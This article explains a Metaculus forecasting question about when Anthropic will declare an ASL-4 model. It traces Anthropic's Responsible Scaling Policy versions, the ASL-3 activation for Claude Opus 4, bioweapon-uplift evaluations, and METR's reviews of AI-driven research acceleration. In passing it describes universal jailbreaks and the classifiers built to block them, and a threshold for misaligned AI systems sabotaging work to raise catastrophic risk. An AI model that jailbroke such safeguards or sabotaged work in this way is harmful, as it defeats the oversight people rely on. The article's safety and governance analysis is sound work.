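# When will Anthropic first declare an ASL-4 model? The Metaculus question, its criteria and its forecasts

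## What is AI Safety Level 4, and what did Anthropic do in May 2025?

Since mid-2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus have been predicting when the AI company Anthropic will first say that one of its models requires AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) safeguards. The question, number 38590, is titled "Date Anthropic reaches ASL-4".

AI Safety Levels come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary public commitment, first issued in September 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Each level is a set of safeguards, and higher-numbered levels require stricter protection against misuse and theft. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first of its models to go above the ASL-2 baseline. The policy required Anthropic to decide at the same time whether the model needed ASL-4,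 and Anthropic concluded that it did not. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, but the Metaculus question is based on the earlier scheme.

### How the policy worked in spring 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch. It sets out in advance capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and the safeguards required once a model reaches them. A Deployment Standard guards against misuse by people with access to the model. A Security Standard guards against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model without any protections. A threshold can require one standard without the other.

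Anthropic first checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo full testing. A model met this threshold if it had a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines training computation with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. It then needed a comprehensive assessment. Under version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025), staff mapped how attackers could use the model, tested it with its safety training removed, tried to draw out its full ability, and forecast how far its scores might rise before the next round of testing. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision.

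If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. It then had to apply ASL-3 and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that ASL-4 was unnecessary. Anthropic could therefore place a model under a higher level without anyone finding that it had the dangerous ability.

The policy named four thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI research and development (AI R&D).

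| Threshold | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | ASL-3 Deployment and ASL-3 Security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improving the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | ASL-4 Deployment and ASL-4 Security (Anthropic "expects" this) |
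| AI R&D-4 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 Security, plus a written case that Anthropic has identified the risks from models with misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerating the rate of effective scaling | At least ASL-4 Security, possibly more, and probably a written case as well |

Despite its number, AI R&D-4 did not by itself require ASL-4 safeguards. Only CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 led to those. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), published with the model, confusingly labels the AI R&D-4 threshold "ASL-4 autonomy", but the safeguards listed beside the label are still ASL-3 Security and the written case. A forecaster who relied on the label would expect an ASL-4 declaration too early.

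Both thresholds were high. Anthropic meant CBRN-4 to cover a model that could bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. A model would cross the AI R&D-5 threshold if two years of progress at the 2018 to early 2024 rate happened, or looked set to happen, within one year. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year in that period: 4.2 times from more computation, 2.8 times from better algorithms and 3 times from improvements after training, the last an informal guess. Two years of growth at that rate is roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35).

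### How ASL-4 got its thresholds

In 2023 Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and left ASL-4 for later. The October 2024 revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), used "ASL" only for safeguards, though the term had previously referred to models as well. It had one CBRN threshold and one AI research threshold, which covered both the automated junior researcher and the dramatic acceleration. Anthropic wrote that it was still working on any thresholds that would make ASL-4 mandatory.

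Those arrived with version 2.1, on 31 March 2025. Anthropic added CBRN-4 and split the AI research threshold in two, which tied ASL-4 to named abilities for the first time. It still said almost nothing about what the level would consist of. It described ASL-4 Security in a parenthesis, as protection against theft of model weights by state-level adversaries, and left further detail on the ASL-4 standards to a future update.

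### The activation of ASL-3

Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, stayed under ASL-2 but did somewhat better than its predecessors on proxy tasks for biological weapons work. According to the full report on the decision, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided after that launch to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had established that they were needed. It wanted the safeguards running before they became mandatory, and it expected the first version to have faults that it could find only by using them in practice.

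*Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's public announcement, describes deployment safeguards aimed narrowly at universal jailbreaks, meaning prompting strategies that reliably defeat a model's defences and let an attacker extract long chains of weapons-related help. The main defence was a set of "constitutional classifiers", separate language models that check Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block a small class of harmful content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also used slower offline monitoring, a bug bounty for people who found universal jailbreaks, and a procedure for retraining the classifiers on new attacks within days or weeks. It did not try to block single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin.

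Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the model weights. The least conventional control was a limit on outbound network traffic. Model weights are very large files, so limiting how fast data can leave gives defenders time to notice a theft. A week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard in version 2.2 of its policy by excluding sophisticated insiders from its scope. Version 2.1 had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the CBRN-3 danger came from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft.

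Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional. It could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but it had not confirmed this, and it said it might return to ASL-2 if further testing cleared the model. The evidence was mixed. Some outside testers told the company that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. The model scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set for a positive finding, and 0.72 on the other, in the middle range that called for more evaluation. On a set of 33 bioweapons knowledge questions, however, it beat experts on only 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and far short of the 27 that would have raised concern.

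### The bioweapons planning trial

The test closest to the threshold's wording was a controlled trial. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric that Anthropic did not publish.

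The control group averaged 25%, give or take 13 points. People with Opus 4 averaged 63%, with the same spread, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. Anthropic expressed the results as "uplift", the assisted score divided by the control score. Uplift was 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4, compared with 1.53 times for Sonnet 3.7 under the same rubric. Anthropic had decided beforehand that uplift of 5 times or more would mean significant additional risk, and that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable.

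Opus 4 therefore fell below the lower threshold, and every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic still judged the result too close to rule out ASL-3. That seems right with groups this small, since a control average of 22% instead of 25% would have raised the ratio above 2.8.

The upper line is harder to defend. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI of eight companies' tests, points out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no group could have reached the level of concern. Ho and Berg allowed that the scale might go higher, because Anthropic had not stated its range. Anthropic also gave an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it, but this has the same problem. Ho and Berg guess that raw uplift means the gain as a share of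 the assisted score, in which case 0.8 is the same line as 5 times. If it means the difference between the two scores, the assisted group would have needed 105%.

The objection matters less for the decision Anthropic made, which depended on the lower threshold. That threshold determined whether ASL-3 could be ruled out, and a model could reach it with an assisted score of 70%. The objection would have mattered more if Anthropic had needed to show that a model had crossed CBRN-3, which the trial could not do on a 100-point scale. Ho and Berg also noted that a written planning exercise leaves out hands-on laboratory skill and largely leaves out access to equipment, which sceptics regard as the real obstacles. They concluded that existing tests were not strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to build such weapons. But because the tests could not rule this out either, they judged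 Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3.

### How Anthropic ruled out ASL-4

For CBRN-4, Anthropic relied on three further tests, but the results were weaker evidence than its stated confidence suggests. The first was a set of "creative biology" questions about engineering harmless organisms. Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41, a difference well within the margins of error. But the questions had no pass mark or human baseline, and the group that wrote them expected experts to score only about 10%. Anthropic treated the result as weak evidence and warned that comparing each model with the last can miss a threshold crossed in small steps.

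The second test had six tasks in computational biology. Every model scored clearly below the level at which Anthropic could no longer rule out the ability on four of them, but a substantial share of outputs scored above it on the other two. Some of the high scores came from answers that the models could look up or had memorised. In the third test, a single specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned the model over two days about designing new weapons. The specialist found some uplift in at least one place, but no overall advance on Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic also said that its account of how a state programme might use a model was preliminary. These results make it plausible that Opus 4 was well short of CBRN-4, mostly because Sonnet 3.7 had been. An Alignment Forum post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, complains more broadly that developers seldom explain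 why strong-looking results on biological threats should count as signs of safety.

The case on AI research was firmer. Anthropic first tested for an early checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Opus 4 passed one of the two checkpoint tests but failed the other, solving an average of 16.6 of 42 hard programming problems when passing required more than half. On the tougher research tasks, it set a company record by making one piece of code run about 73 times faster, but it fell short of the threshold on the hard version of that task and did worse than Sonnet 3.7 on a second suite of research problems. Anthropic also surveyed its own researchers, who all agreed that the model could not do an entry-level researcher's job. That ruled out AI R&D-4, which would not have triggered ASL-4 anyway, and by implication AI R&D-5, since a model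 that cannot replace a junior researcher is unlikely to double the pace of the field.

### The promise to define ASL-4

On the day of the launch, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises. Anthropic had promised in its 2023 policy to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It had now released a model under ASL-3, but Lovely wrote that its current policy did not publicly define ASL-4.

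An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 text was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, the company added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. This is correct, and the system card shows that Anthropic tested Opus 4 with those thresholds in mind. Lovely replied that Anthropic had originally promised to have both thresholds and "warning sign evaluations" ready before it trained an ASL-3 model. The policy contained the thresholds but not the evaluations.

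One reader of the article asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it had never found that Opus 4 was over the ASL-3 threshold. This reading would let a developer postpone the duty for as long as its tests stayed inconclusive, which is when advance definitions are most useful. In any case, Anthropic had already withdrawn its commitment to define the next level's evaluations by the time it developed models at the current one, according to the 31 March 2025 entry in the policy's changelog. Its reason was that dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels, and it promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

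The withdrawal was on record seven weeks before the launch, but Lovely found that the main version history on Anthropic's website did not flag it and that readers had to open a marked-up PDF to see it discussed. "Quietly" is a fair description of the web page but too strong for the policy document. Lovely has the better case on the substance, because Anthropic dropped its promise to settle the tests in advance and said only that it would revisit the question later. The ASL-4 Deployment Standard had no published contents when Opus 4 went on sale.

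## What does the Metaculus question ask, and what would resolve it?

Question 38590 asks when Anthropic will reach ASL-4, with Anthropic as the source. It belongs to the Risk Threshold Forecasting community on Metaculus, which also forecasts the individual thresholds in Anthropic's policy. The text describes the activation of ASL-3 on 22 May 2025 as recent, so the community wrote the question after that date. The community opened a companion question about CBRN-4, Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025), on 25 June, and another about AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025), on 2 July.

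A copy of the question exists on Manifold, where users bet play money on markets that other users write and settle. Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4 [metaculus]* reproduces the background section but not the resolution criteria or the fine print. The user who copied it added that the result must be "as reported by Anthropic" and that the criteria "closely track the intuitive spirit of the question". How the Metaculus question would resolve can therefore only be inferred from its title, its background and the wording of its companion questions.

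Anthropic must do the reporting itself, so a leak would not count, and neither would a conclusion by a government institute or an outside tester that a Claude model had ASL-4 abilities. By contrast, the creator of Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3* accepted a disclosure from any credible research institution, as long as it referred to the ASL framework.

Both companion questions ask when Anthropic will "first report" a threshold, which suggests that the date of the declaration counts. If a model finished training in March and Anthropic declared it ASL-4 in June, the question would probably resolve to June. The Manifold market just mentioned counted from the end of training instead.

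### How far ahead the question looks

On a Metaculus date question, forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates and can put some of it after the last one. For example, in Metaculus' *When will it be reported (in mainstream media) that Open AI thinks* (2024), a question about OpenAI's own scale of AI progress, the range ended on 31 December 2064 and the only forecaster had put 0.1% on a later date. If the event has not happened by the end of the range, Metaculus resolves the question to "after the upper bound", and forecasters who put more probability there score better. The question would therefore still resolve, rather than be voided, if Anthropic declared no ASL-4 model within the range. The probability beyond the range is included in the median, so a median date of 2028 means that forecasters see an even chance of a declaration by then, after allowing for the possibility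 that one never comes.

The last date for question 38590 is uncertain. A third-party list of forecasting questions gives 30 December 2027, but this is hard to reconcile with the companion questions, since the CBRN-4 question closes on 1 January 2036 and the AI R&D question on 1 January 2041. CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 are the findings that would lead to ASL-4, so the community had little reason to follow them for a decade or more but ASL-4 itself for only two and a half years. The Manifold copy also suggests a later date, because its answers extend to the second half of 2030.

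The December 2027 date may be a forecast recorded as a deadline, since it falls between the companion questions' estimates of October 2027 for CBRN-4 and February 2028 for AI R&D-5. The question's range probably ends in the 2030s or later. If the list is right and the deadline is December 2027, a declaration in January 2028 would score the same as one in 2040 or none at all.

### An error in the background

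The question writers quoted the CBRN-4, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds accurately but misdated them to the October 2024 policy update. The version history on Anthropic's website (2026) dates them to March 2025, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) contains all three as quoted in the question's background. The writers probably used a current copy of the policy and took the date from its last major revision.

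This slip would affect the outcome only if the fine print tied resolution to the October 2024 text, which had no threshold that made ASL-4 mandatory. The background's wording is a bigger problem. It describes the thresholds as abilities that might lead Anthropic to "classify a model as ASL-4", a usage from 2023 that Anthropic had dropped by the time the question opened. Strictly, a model could then need or have ASL-4 safeguards, but the model itself could not be ASL-4.

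### Requiring a level and reaching it

In the policy's own terms, the question could mean when Anthropic will first say that a model requires ASL-4 safeguards, or when it will first say that a model has reached a threshold that calls for them. The answers can differ because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the safeguards if Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached such a threshold, even if it had not yet found that the model had done so.

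This situation arose at ASL-3 with Opus 4, and the creators of at least four Manifold markets had to decide how to handle it.

Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* had the strictest wording. It required Anthropic to assert "clearly, credibly, and without hedging" that one of its systems was ASL-3. After the launch of Opus 4, the market's creator quoted Anthropic's statement that it had activated the ASL-3 standards and proposed to resolve the market to YES the next morning unless anyone objected. A trader objected, pointing out that Anthropic had expressly said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold. The creator agreed that this was significant hedging and decided to wait for a final determination. A saved copy of the page shows the market still open at 89%, and no record of its final resolution has been found. Under its rules, the market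 would resolve to NO on 1 January 2026 if Anthropic had made no qualifying announcement by then.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had given himself more discretion. In Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* he promised to give Anthropic's statements great weight but to settle the market on his own best judgement. It resolved to YES on 23 May, the day after the launch. A trader had objected that the market was about ASL-3 abilities, not ASL-3 measures. The reply in the comments was that having to deploy the precautions makes a model ASL-3, because "that's how actual danger works". This argument has some merit, because Mowshowitz had used Anthropic's 2023 definition, under which an ASL-3 system substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse. A developer can have good reason to think that risk has risen before it can prove what a model can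 do.

The rules of the market that accepted any credible institution already included a six-month wait after the first disclosure, in case an older model turned out to qualify. The market's creator provisionally treated the May announcement as an ASL-3 disclosure and said it would no longer count if Anthropic moved the model back to ASL-2 during the wait. The market resolved on 24 November.

Another Manifold market concerned which danger, misuse or autonomy, would first qualify an Anthropic model for ASL-3. Its creator called the May announcement "a bit dicey" and ruled that it did not count yet. In November 2025 the creator planned to accept a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, as a much clearer case, because Anthropic wrote in that model's system card that it had "determined ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate". But that sentence is also about safeguards. It does not report that the model had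 crossed CBRN-3, the kind of finding the creator had earlier held out for.

The four creators worked from the same announcement, but one market closed within a day, two creators waited six months before they were ready to settle, and the creator with the strictest wording was still waiting when the page was saved. On a question scored by date, a gap that large can matter as much as a forecaster's view of how fast the models are improving.

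### How three announcements would fare

The table applies both readings to three things that Anthropic might have announced under the 2025 policy.

| Announcement | Reading A: a model requires ASL-4 safeguards | Reading B: a model has reached a threshold for ASL-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A model has crossed CBRN-4 | Resolves, almost certainly | Resolves |
| Anthropic activates ASL-4 safeguards because it cannot rule out CBRN-4 | Resolves | Stays open until Anthropic makes a finding |
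| A model has crossed AI R&D-4 and nothing else | Stays open | Stays open |

**A finding of CBRN-4** is the safest case for resolving the question. *AI and Biological Risk*, a newsletter post on forecasting these thresholds, treats any model that reaches CBRN-4 as ASL-4. Anthropic only expected CBRN-4 to require the ASL-4 standards, so it could in principle have announced the finding and applied different standards. Even then, the question should resolve, because it lists CBRN-4 among the findings that might lead to ASL-4, and a reader following its "intuitive spirit" would probably not insist on the label. The companion question on CBRN-4 would resolve on the same announcement.

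The missing fine print matters most if Anthropic activates its ASL-4 safeguards as a precaution. The title supports resolving the question in that case, because it refers to Anthropic reaching ASL-4, not a model. A company that has put its ASL-4 safeguards into operation has reached ASL-4 in an ordinary sense, and arguably the only sense left, since the levels are sets of safeguards. The background also opens with the activation of ASL-3, which suggests that the question was meant to cover a similar activation of ASL-4.

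On the other hand, the question writers clearly understood that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, and they still chose the word "reaches". Their companion questions ask about systems that have "reached or surpassed" a threshold, and a precautionary step would not satisfy that wording. If they meant the same thing by "reaches" in question 38590, it too would resolve only after a finding that a model had reached the threshold.

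Activation would more likely than not resolve the ASL-4 question, but this is not settled. If it did, the CBRN-4 question would stay open, and the two outcomes would not contradict each other.

In a weaker version of this case, Anthropic might decide on the safeguards before establishing a need for them, as it did with ASL-3, and then apply ASL-4 to a model it had shown to be below every relevant threshold. The safeguards would then be voluntary, and the announcement would satisfy neither reading in the table. Only the literal title, which refers to the company reaching ASL-4, would support resolving the question.

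**A finding of AI R&D-4 alone** should not resolve the question, because AI R&D-4 did not call for ASL-4 safeguards. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic still said that crossing this threshold required a written case about misalignment risks. The question writers added a note that AI R&D-4 might not require ASL-4 protections. They also gave AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 separate dates in their companion question, so a finding at the lower threshold can be recorded there. A dispute is still possible, because the writers listed AI R&D-4 with the two thresholds that do lead to ASL-4, and because the Opus 4 system card uses the misleading label "ASL-4 autonomy".

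AI R&D-5 raises a smaller difficulty, because the policy attached ASL-4 Security to it but not the ASL-4 Deployment Standard. Anthropic could have declared only the security half of ASL-4, or skipped ASL-4 altogether, since the policy allowed a threshold to trigger a jump of two levels or more. The phrase "reach or surpass" in the Manifold title covers skipping the level. The security half alone would probably count too, because the writers listed AI R&D-5 without the reservation they attached to AI R&D-4.

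Other question writers have avoided some of these problems by defining the event more precisely. A Manifold market on when any laboratory will release a model "under ASL-4 measures" depends on the safeguards used. A later question from the forecasting company FutureSearch, *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, counts either a formal statement that a model crosses a next-tier threshold or the activation of equivalent safeguards, so a precautionary activation would resolve it immediately.

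Some writers also planned for changes in Anthropic's rules. Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies*, another market about ASL-3, would be void one year after Anthropic announced a policy that prevented it from disclosing the result. The background to question 38590 has no such provision, nor does it provide for a policy that stops using the thresholds the question depends on. Anthropic adopted such a policy eight months after the companion questions opened.

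## Has Anthropic said anything since May 2025 that would count?

Anthropic has probably said nothing since May 2025 that would count. By 4 December 2026, it had made no known statement that a particular model required ASL-4 safeguards or had reached a threshold that used to require them. It came closest when it said in a share prospectus of 10 November 2026 that it had met the AI research threshold in its current policy. That threshold is derived from AI R&D-5, which once required ASL-4 Security. But Anthropic named no model, and by then its policy no longer tied any threshold to ASL-4.

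### The last findings under the 2025 thresholds

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 while the 2025 thresholds still applied, and placed neither under ASL-4. In November 2025, it chose ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4.5. In February 2026, it published its first Risk Report, a periodic public assessment of the dangers its models pose. In that report, Anthropic defended its view of Opus 4.6's research ability and argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

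METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, checked that argument with access to unpublished material. It concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported the "very low" rating. METR (2026) released two versions of the review on 8 May, the second written to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

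METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but did not find that Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold. AI research had been the firmer half of Anthropic's case against ASL-4 for Opus 4, but a year later METR, an outside reviewer with privileged access, did not find Anthropic's argument on AI research convincing.

### What version 3.0 did to the levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argued that this could backfire, because if a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not commit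 to following the industry recommendations on its own.

The levels remain in a one-paragraph appendix, "Notes on ASLs". Anthropic wrote that it still uses them to describe the safeguards it maintains for existing models. It stopped using them to specify what more capable models will need because it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid. For those models, it prefers to ask what argument a developer should make about the remaining risk, and which attackers the argument should cover.

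The appendix is identical in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest known edition, which took effect on 8 July 2026. That document does not contain the term "ASL-4".

Anthropic could still declare a model ASL-4 by strengthening its safeguards, calling the new set ASL-4 and applying it to the model. The appendix would allow this because the safeguards would then be present ones. But no test result obliges Anthropic to do so, and it has published no list of what the set would contain. The declaration would be weaker than one under the 2025 policy because it would depend on what Anthropic chose to call its safeguards rather than on a finding about the model.

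### How the new thresholds compare with the old ones

The new policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 and CB-2) and one for automated research. A fourth covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where they have enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

| 2025 threshold | Nearest equivalent in version 3.4 | Anthropic's own plan at that threshold |
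|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | CB-1: significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections |
| CBRN-4 | CB-2: replacing the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses |
| AI R&D-4 | No direct equivalent, though the misalignment threshold covers the same worry about sabotage | Describe the systems' abilities, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports |
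| AI R&D-5 | Automated R&D: replacing all of Anthropic's research staff, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, full logging of critical AI development, alignment assessments, better internal attack testing and externally reviewed Risk Reports |

So a finding that a model had crossed CB-2 would still commit Anthropic only to protections at the ASL-3 standard or better. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, reads the policy the same way in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI adds that at the automated R&D threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work.

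Anthropic has already changed CB-2 once. The February version covered significant help to, for example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", which is close to CBRN-4, but it counted only weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In version 3.3, on 26 May 2026, Anthropic lowered the damage required to a level comparable to COVID-19 or worse and raised the ability required of the model. A model must now be able to stand in for one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. With its help, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes could take a weapon from design to release.

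CB-2 describes much the same scenario as CBRN-4, but it leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and requires the model to replace expertise rather than substantially improve a team's work. An announcement from Anthropic that a model had crossed CB-2 would be good evidence that it had also crossed CBRN-4. But a finding that a model is below CB-2 does not rule out CBRN-4, because the model could plausibly speed up such a team enough to cross CBRN-4 and still fall short of CB-2.

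The AI research threshold has moved further from its 2025 form. In version 3.0 Anthropic kept the test from AI R&D-5 almost unchanged, asking whether a model could compress two years of 2018 to 2024 progress into one. It amended the test in April and again in July. Anthropic now considers the threshold met if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

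For a dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities overall to improve at twice the normal rate. Doubling means two years of progress in one, as it did for AI R&D-5. The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still more acceleration.

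In the July revision, Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but progress from other sources slowed, leaving the overall pace flat. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Anthropic conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

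AI R&D-5 and the February test both described something a model could do, but the dramatic acceleration test describes how fast AI is improving. Anthropic can therefore meet that threshold as a company without finding that any one model has met it.

### From "low" risk in August to the November prospectus

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, covered the period to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by a security blogger at ai.rud.is, says Anthropic kept its rating for automated R&D at "low" but with less conviction, because models were scoring too high on its best task-based tests for the results to reveal much about their limits.

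The August report also disclosed a gap in Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap does not directly affect the Metaculus question, which depends on what Anthropic reports. But a declared level describes the safeguards Anthropic intends to have, and some of them may not be working.

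With its task-based tests saturated, Anthropic relied more on estimates of the pace of progress, which rose through the autumn. In August it wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic put the acceleration at a factor of 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR published its own findings.

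Anthropic was by then preparing to sell shares to the public, and filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, compares the relevant paragraph in the three versions of the prospectus. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the first amendment, on 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

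### METR's review

Three days later, METR published two reports based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) re-examined the August assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

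The disagreement was narrow. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the unredacted August report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Anthropic's public phrase, "less than a factor of 2", was therefore only just accurate, and METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

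METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) extended the analysis to the autumn. It tracked the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on a combined index of benchmarks. The scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

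If METR is right about the 80%, automated research easily meets the policy's requirement that it plausibly account for a substantial part of any doubling. METR also found no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. The doubling itself is uncertain, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above 2. Anthropic and METR could reasonably disagree about it from the same data.

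Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra was less cautious than the review. After reading her colleagues' report alongside the policy, she said the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. The review's doubts concerned the models of 15 July, so Anthropic could have been right about those models and the threshold could still have been crossed by the autumn.

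### The card of 9 November and the filing of 10 November

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In its system card, as Zinner quotes it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It said more firmly that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff.

The next day Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Zinner, Anthropic now said it had determined that "we have met this threshold". It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. It also removed a line saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

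Zinner argues that the card and the filing can both be true, since the card covers only one model, while the filing describes the company's direction. The wording of the policy supports this. The test is about the pace of progress, and Anthropic may count an acceleration it expects, so the test can be met even if no existing model has crossed the threshold. Allowing expectations also makes practical sense, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has been done, and a company that waited for them would decide on safety measures too late.

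But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish.

### Does the 10 November statement resolve the question?

One can reasonably argue that the question should resolve, because its writers listed AI R&D-5 among the abilities that could lead to ASL-4, and Anthropic has now reported meeting the threshold that replaced it. The new threshold is probably at least as hard to meet, since its baseline is the fastest sustained progress without AI help, while AI R&D-5 used the 2018 to 2024 rate. The comparison is inexact because the two measure progress differently.

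Anthropic also recommends that any developer at this threshold have security roughly at level 4 on the research organisation RAND's five-level scale. It wants protection strong enough to stop even top-tier states from stealing a model's weights and using them to cause a catastrophe. This closely resembles its brief 2025 description of ASL-4 Security. The question's title also refers to Anthropic reaching ASL-4, which a company could do without naming a model.

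The case would have been even stronger under the old rules, because Anthropic had to show that a model was below a threshold. Anthropic described its assessment of Mythos 5.2 as uncertain. If it had written that about AI R&D-5 in 2025, it would have struggled to avoid at least ASL-4 Security.

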